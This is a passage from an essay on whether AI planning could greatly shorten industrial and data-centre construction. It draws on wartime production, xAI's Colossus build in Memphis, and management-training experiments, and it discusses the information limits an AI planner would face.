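| Planning ten times faster, building put up while the machines are on order | 12 | 2.0 |
| The same, with machines ordered four months before the project starts | 7 | 3.4 |

A human manager who chooses the machines early and orders them immediately shortens the build almost as much as an AI that plans ten times faster but still does the steps one after another. Doing both halves the build time. After that, the equipment determines how long the build takes, and more intelligent design work saves at most a month.

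The seven-month plan requires someone to buy machines before anyone has decided to build the plant. The eight-month wait still happens, but half of it falls before the seven months begin. An AI could reduce the buyer's risk by forecasting which machines many different plants will need, though a buyer who is wrong still pays for machines that no plant will use.

Todd guesses that superintelligence would make the expansion 2 to 10 times faster. Some of that speedup could come from starting more plants at once, as well as from building each one faster. But building the plant in this example five times faster would mean finishing it in under five months. Construction and testing alone take six months, so the physical work would have to speed up too.

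### How wartime managers saved time

Wartime managers overlapped steps whenever they could. The army broke ground for the Pentagon in September 1941, when the architects had barely begun the drawings. The architects finished most of the design by the following June, and builders completed the Pentagon in January 1943, 16 months after work began. Builders sometimes got ahead of the drawings and used materials that differed from the plans. The B-29 programme also overlapped design, testing and factory building, and then needed modification centres to fix the finished aircraft.

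Wartime managers could overlap steps without much information if they tolerated rework and had the money to pay for it. Better information would have made overlapping cheaper, because a designer who knows which parts of a plan will not change can release those parts first. Identifying those parts may be a more valuable use of AI than drawing the plans faster. If an AI made it safe to start the foundations and order the machines before the rest of the design was settled, ordinary companies could overlap steps that today only a government or a very rich company would risk overlapping.

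Longer hours mostly required money. The average working week in American manufacturing rose from 38 hours in 1940 to 45 in 1944, and employers paid extra for overtime. Running three shifts also requires three crews, and better scheduling cannot increase the number of electricians.

Standard designs needed both engineering and official authority. The best-known example is the Liberty cargo ship. The first took 244 days to build, but by 1943 the typical time was about 40 days. Yards built large sections side by side and then welded them together, so each hull spent less time on the slipway, the sloping berth where workers assembled it. Engineers had to plan sections that would fit, which an AI might do very well. Officials also had to keep ordering a ship that could reach only about 11 knots, although captains would have preferred a faster one.

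The wartime expansion was also wasteful. The government ended up with too many machine tools and cancelled aluminium plants it had already ordered. Some Liberty hulls cracked, and three ships broke in two. Better forecasts would have prevented some of this, but in 1940 nobody could know how many tools the war would need, and accepting waste allowed the government to act anyway.

Building very fast would be expensive even for an AI with all these methods. Davidson and Hadshar note that doubling the number of robots in five months would require building new factories in weeks, whereas a factory now takes one to two years. They expect very large cost penalties at that speed and think it would probably also require new technology. This is one reason they lengthen an estimated doubling time from five months to between one and two years, before allowing for cheaper AI labour.

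### What xAI had ready before it built Colossus

The best-known recent example of fast building is Colossus, the Memphis data centre where xAI trained its Grok models. xAI says in *Our gigafactory of compute* that others told it to expect the project to take 24 months, and that it finished in 122 days in 2024. Charles Liang, who runs the server maker Super Micro, told Fortune (2025) that such a project usually takes a year or longer. NVIDIA, which made the 100,000 processors, says that training began 19 days after the first rack arrived.

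All three companies benefit from the story of a quick build, but outside figures also suggest it was quick. When Epoch AI estimates opening dates for large data centres, it allows 150 days from a finished roof to first operation for fitting out the interior, installing racks and connecting the network. xAI did that work, and the rest of the refit, in less time.

xAI built Colossus in a 750,000-square-foot factory that Electrolux had closed in 2020. According to Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*, Musk said that building from scratch could have taken up to two years, so the company looked for a vacant factory. The building already had a 20-inch water main, a 16-inch gas main and an 8-megawatt connection to a substation. A local development official told Memphis television station WREG that many companies had wanted it. She also said xAI was demanding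 a quick start as of 3 March 2024, two months before the company's 122-day timeline begins, so that timeline leaves out at least part of the search for a site.

xAI finished the data centre before its full electricity supply was ready. In mid-2024 MLGW was enlarging a nearby substation to 50 megawatts, but the data centre could use up to 150. The Daily Memphian's *From partial records to massive bills* (2026) reports that xAI, judging from its bills, did not fully connect to a new substation until April 2025, roughly seven months after the 122-day build ended. xAI made up the shortfall with temporary gas turbines. A 2025 flyover found 35 turbines, at a time when xAI had applied for a permit for 15 permanent ones.

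xAI reduced construction by using an existing building, started training while the permanent power connection was still under way, and paid for whatever it needed. Good planning surely helped, but xAI also had money and was willing to run generators in the meantime, and better planning provides neither.

xAI's second Memphis site, Colossus 2, reached 200 megawatts in six months, while similar projects by Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI took about 15, according to figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis in Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*. That 2.5-fold gap is half the one Kokotajlo sees between SpaceX and Blue Origin, and it covers several rivals doing much the same job. Some of xAI's lead again came from how it got power. Mississippi let it run portable turbines for up to a year without air permits, and by July 2026 state regulators counted 69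 of them at the site that supplies Colossus 2.

The haste made commercial sense. Scientific American cites an estimate that AI data centres can earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. At that rate, opening 200 megawatts nine months early is worth $1.5 billion to $1.8 billion. The haste also caused problems for neighbours. Residents have sued over the noise, and the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, has sued over the missing permits. xAI also stopped work on a partly built water-recycling plant, which would cost another $100 million to finish.

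A build-up that needed hundreds of such sites would run out of empty factories beside gas mains. Alexander suggests on Astral Codex Ten that special economic zones could go on any land, even a random desert, because the AIs would not mind. Building there would avoid neighbours and many permits, but the AIs would have to build the mains, substations and roads that xAI found in place in Memphis. Memphis was also reaching a limit by January 2025, when xAI talked of a million processors. Doug McGowen, the head of MLGW, called the available energy "a physics problem, not a political problem", because the transmission lines could carry only so much without new infrastructure (Fortune, 2025).

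### What experiments on management have found

Colossus shows what is possible with an exceptional team and budget. Experiments on ordinary firms better show how much improved management adds when little else changes. The US government ran a very large one during the war, largely by accident.

The Training Within Industry programme offered free courses to firms with war contracts. The courses taught supervisors how to train new workers, manage and motivate people, and improve working methods. The programme had too few instructors, and each could teach only one course in one small district. Of the 11,575 firms that applied, 7% received all three courses, 45% received one or two, and 48% received none.

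Bianchi and Giorcelli (2021), in *The Dynamics and Spillovers of Management Interventions*, used this shortage to compare trained firms with applicants that missed out. The two groups had similar characteristics and had followed the same trends before the programme. Within a year of training, the trained firms had 5.3% higher sales and 6% higher productivity. The gain in sales peaked at 21.7% in the eighth year, and the gain in productivity reached 27% after ten. Suppliers and customers of trained firms improved as well. In a comment on the paper, Lima, Moeller and colleagues (2023) reproduced the main results and found that they held up under other methods.

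For an expansion that lasts three years, the gains of the early years matter most, and they were modest. Most of the benefit came after the war. An AI would have the clear advantage of being able to give every applicant tailored advice at once. The programme's administrators had wanted to give each firm such advice but gave up because they lacked the staff. If all the applicants, instead of about half, had made the 6% gain in the first year, the average gain would have risen from roughly 3% to 6%, which is useful but not enough to transform an industry.

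Firms that start out badly run can gain more. J-PAL's *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India* describes an experiment with 17 large textile companies around Mumbai, with 28 plants. In 2008, researchers working with a consulting firm randomly assigned the companies to a treatment or comparison group. Consultants spent a month diagnosing problems at every plant, then four more months at the 11 treated companies introducing some of 38 standard practices, such as recording defects, maintaining machines regularly and keeping the floor tidy. Productivity rose 16.6% within a year, output rose 9.4%, and defects fell by about half.

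The treated companies also opened more plants over the next three years. This gain in throughput is the most direct evidence on expansion in either study, but it does not show that any plant was built faster.

Many owners had not known about the practices or had not believed they would be profitable, which suggests that information alone can be very valuable. But in some of these plants, oil stains and broken threads were so common that a fifth of the workforce spent its time checking and mending cloth. A modern car plant has far fewer obvious faults to fix.

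Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) found in *Do Management Interventions Last?* that nine years after the experiment, the treated plants had also dropped about half of the practices because managers had left and directors had lacked the time. An AI does not resign or run short of attention, so it might maintain such gains better than people do. But the American firms kept their gains even though many of their top managers left after the war, so turnover need not undo good training.

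Neither result is near the threefold gain that Davidson and Hadshar expect from better-run organisations. The comparison is not entirely fair, since a few months of advice is far less help than an AI running a whole firm all day. But their figure also reflects differences between firms unrelated to management, so the effect of AI management on a typical American plant is probably well below threefold, at least in the first years.

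### AI in engineering and planning so far

Software development is an example of AI speeding up one step of a longer process. Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported in September 2026 that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180%, while releases of finished software rose only 30% and downloads did not rise to match. Producing a release also requires people to decide what to build, review and test the code, and fix what breaks.

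Critical-path arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how large that other part is. If coding became 2.8 times faster and everything else stayed the same, a 1.3-fold rise in releases would mean that coding had taken about 36% of the time. That is close to planning's share of the 24-month build (10/24, or 42%). The comparison is loose, because more coding activity may mean longer programs rather than faster work. Still, software teams don't have to pour concrete or wait for turbines, so a factory is unlikely to gain more from a similar improvement in one step.

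Measurements for factories and power stations are much scarcer. ALICE Technologies, which sells AI software for construction schedules, has advertised that its software shortens projects by an average of 17%. That would cut about four months from a 24-month build, a speed-up of 1.2. An independent comparison of similar projects with and without the software would be much better evidence than the seller's own figure.

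Nuclear companies have also begun to use AI for paperwork and planning. In 2025 Westinghouse and Google announced that they had used AI to generate and improve work packages, the detailed instructions for each piece of construction, for Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor. Microsoft and the Idaho National Laboratory announced a tool that drafts the engineering and safety reports that reactor licences require. These tools address delays in planning and drafting, which thinking can shorten, but it will be years before anyone can tell whether they make reactors open sooner.

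### Whether an AI planner could know enough

Optimists can reply that all this evidence concerns people, or AI that helps with single steps. An AI that planned the whole expansion could track every supplier's capacity, stocks and delivery dates, and revise the plan whenever there was a delay. It would order machines as soon as it found that several plants would need them. If one site's switchgear was late, it would send the electricians to another site. It could also process the reports that overwhelmed the War Production Board.

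Reliable planning might also reduce hoarding like that seen in 1942, since managers have less reason to stock up when deliveries arrive on time.

But the planner still depends on what firms report. Suppose a gear maker can supply 240 sets of gears and three robot makers each need 100. The planner shares out the gears in proportion to requests, so if all three are honest, each gets 80. If two of them ask for 150, they get 90 each and the honest firm gets only 60, so next time it will exaggerate too. A faster computer does not help, because it would still be working from inflated requests. Buyers did something similar in the chip shortage of 2021, when they placed duplicate orders with several suppliers.

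A planner could get around this by checking stocks itself, for example with warehouse cameras. It could also charge for each set of gears, which would make exaggeration expensive. Neither method would reveal the lowest price a supplier would accept, and the commenter on Forethought's podcast page thought a planner would struggle to learn this sort of private information. The commenter makes an exception for agents who all want the same thing, because they have no reason to mislead each other.

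In an AI-directed expansion, that exception might cover factories that one company owns and a single AI system runs. It would not cover a mirror maker in Germany or a magnet exporter in China, because their owners profit from keeping costs and spare capacity private, and their governments may also have reasons to withhold that information. An AI planner would therefore help most inside a large company and least with the specialised suppliers that have the longest lead times.

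Unwritten skills are a separate difficulty. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* discusses, the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the economy over decades. They point out that companies keep much valuable knowledge as trade secrets, and that much more exists only in employees' habits. Records can also mislead. A tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate in its maker's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

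Training Within Industry partly addressed the problem of unwritten skill. Its course on instruction taught supervisors to break a job into steps that a beginner could follow, a method that came from the First World War, when the government wanted ten times as many shipyard workers. An AI that watched thousands of skilled workers through headset cameras could turn their skill into instructions far more thoroughly. The writer Dwarkesh Patel adds that once an AI has an expert's skill, a company could make a million copies of that AI.

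The AI has to learn the skill before anyone can copy it, and how long that takes depends on how soon it can see whether the work went well. A welder can inspect a joint within minutes, but a silicon wafer spends about three months in an advanced chip plant. An engineer who changes an early step may wait most of that time to learn how the change affects finished chips. An AI could run many such trials in parallel and learn more from each, but if each trial depended on the result of the last, it could complete only about four a year.
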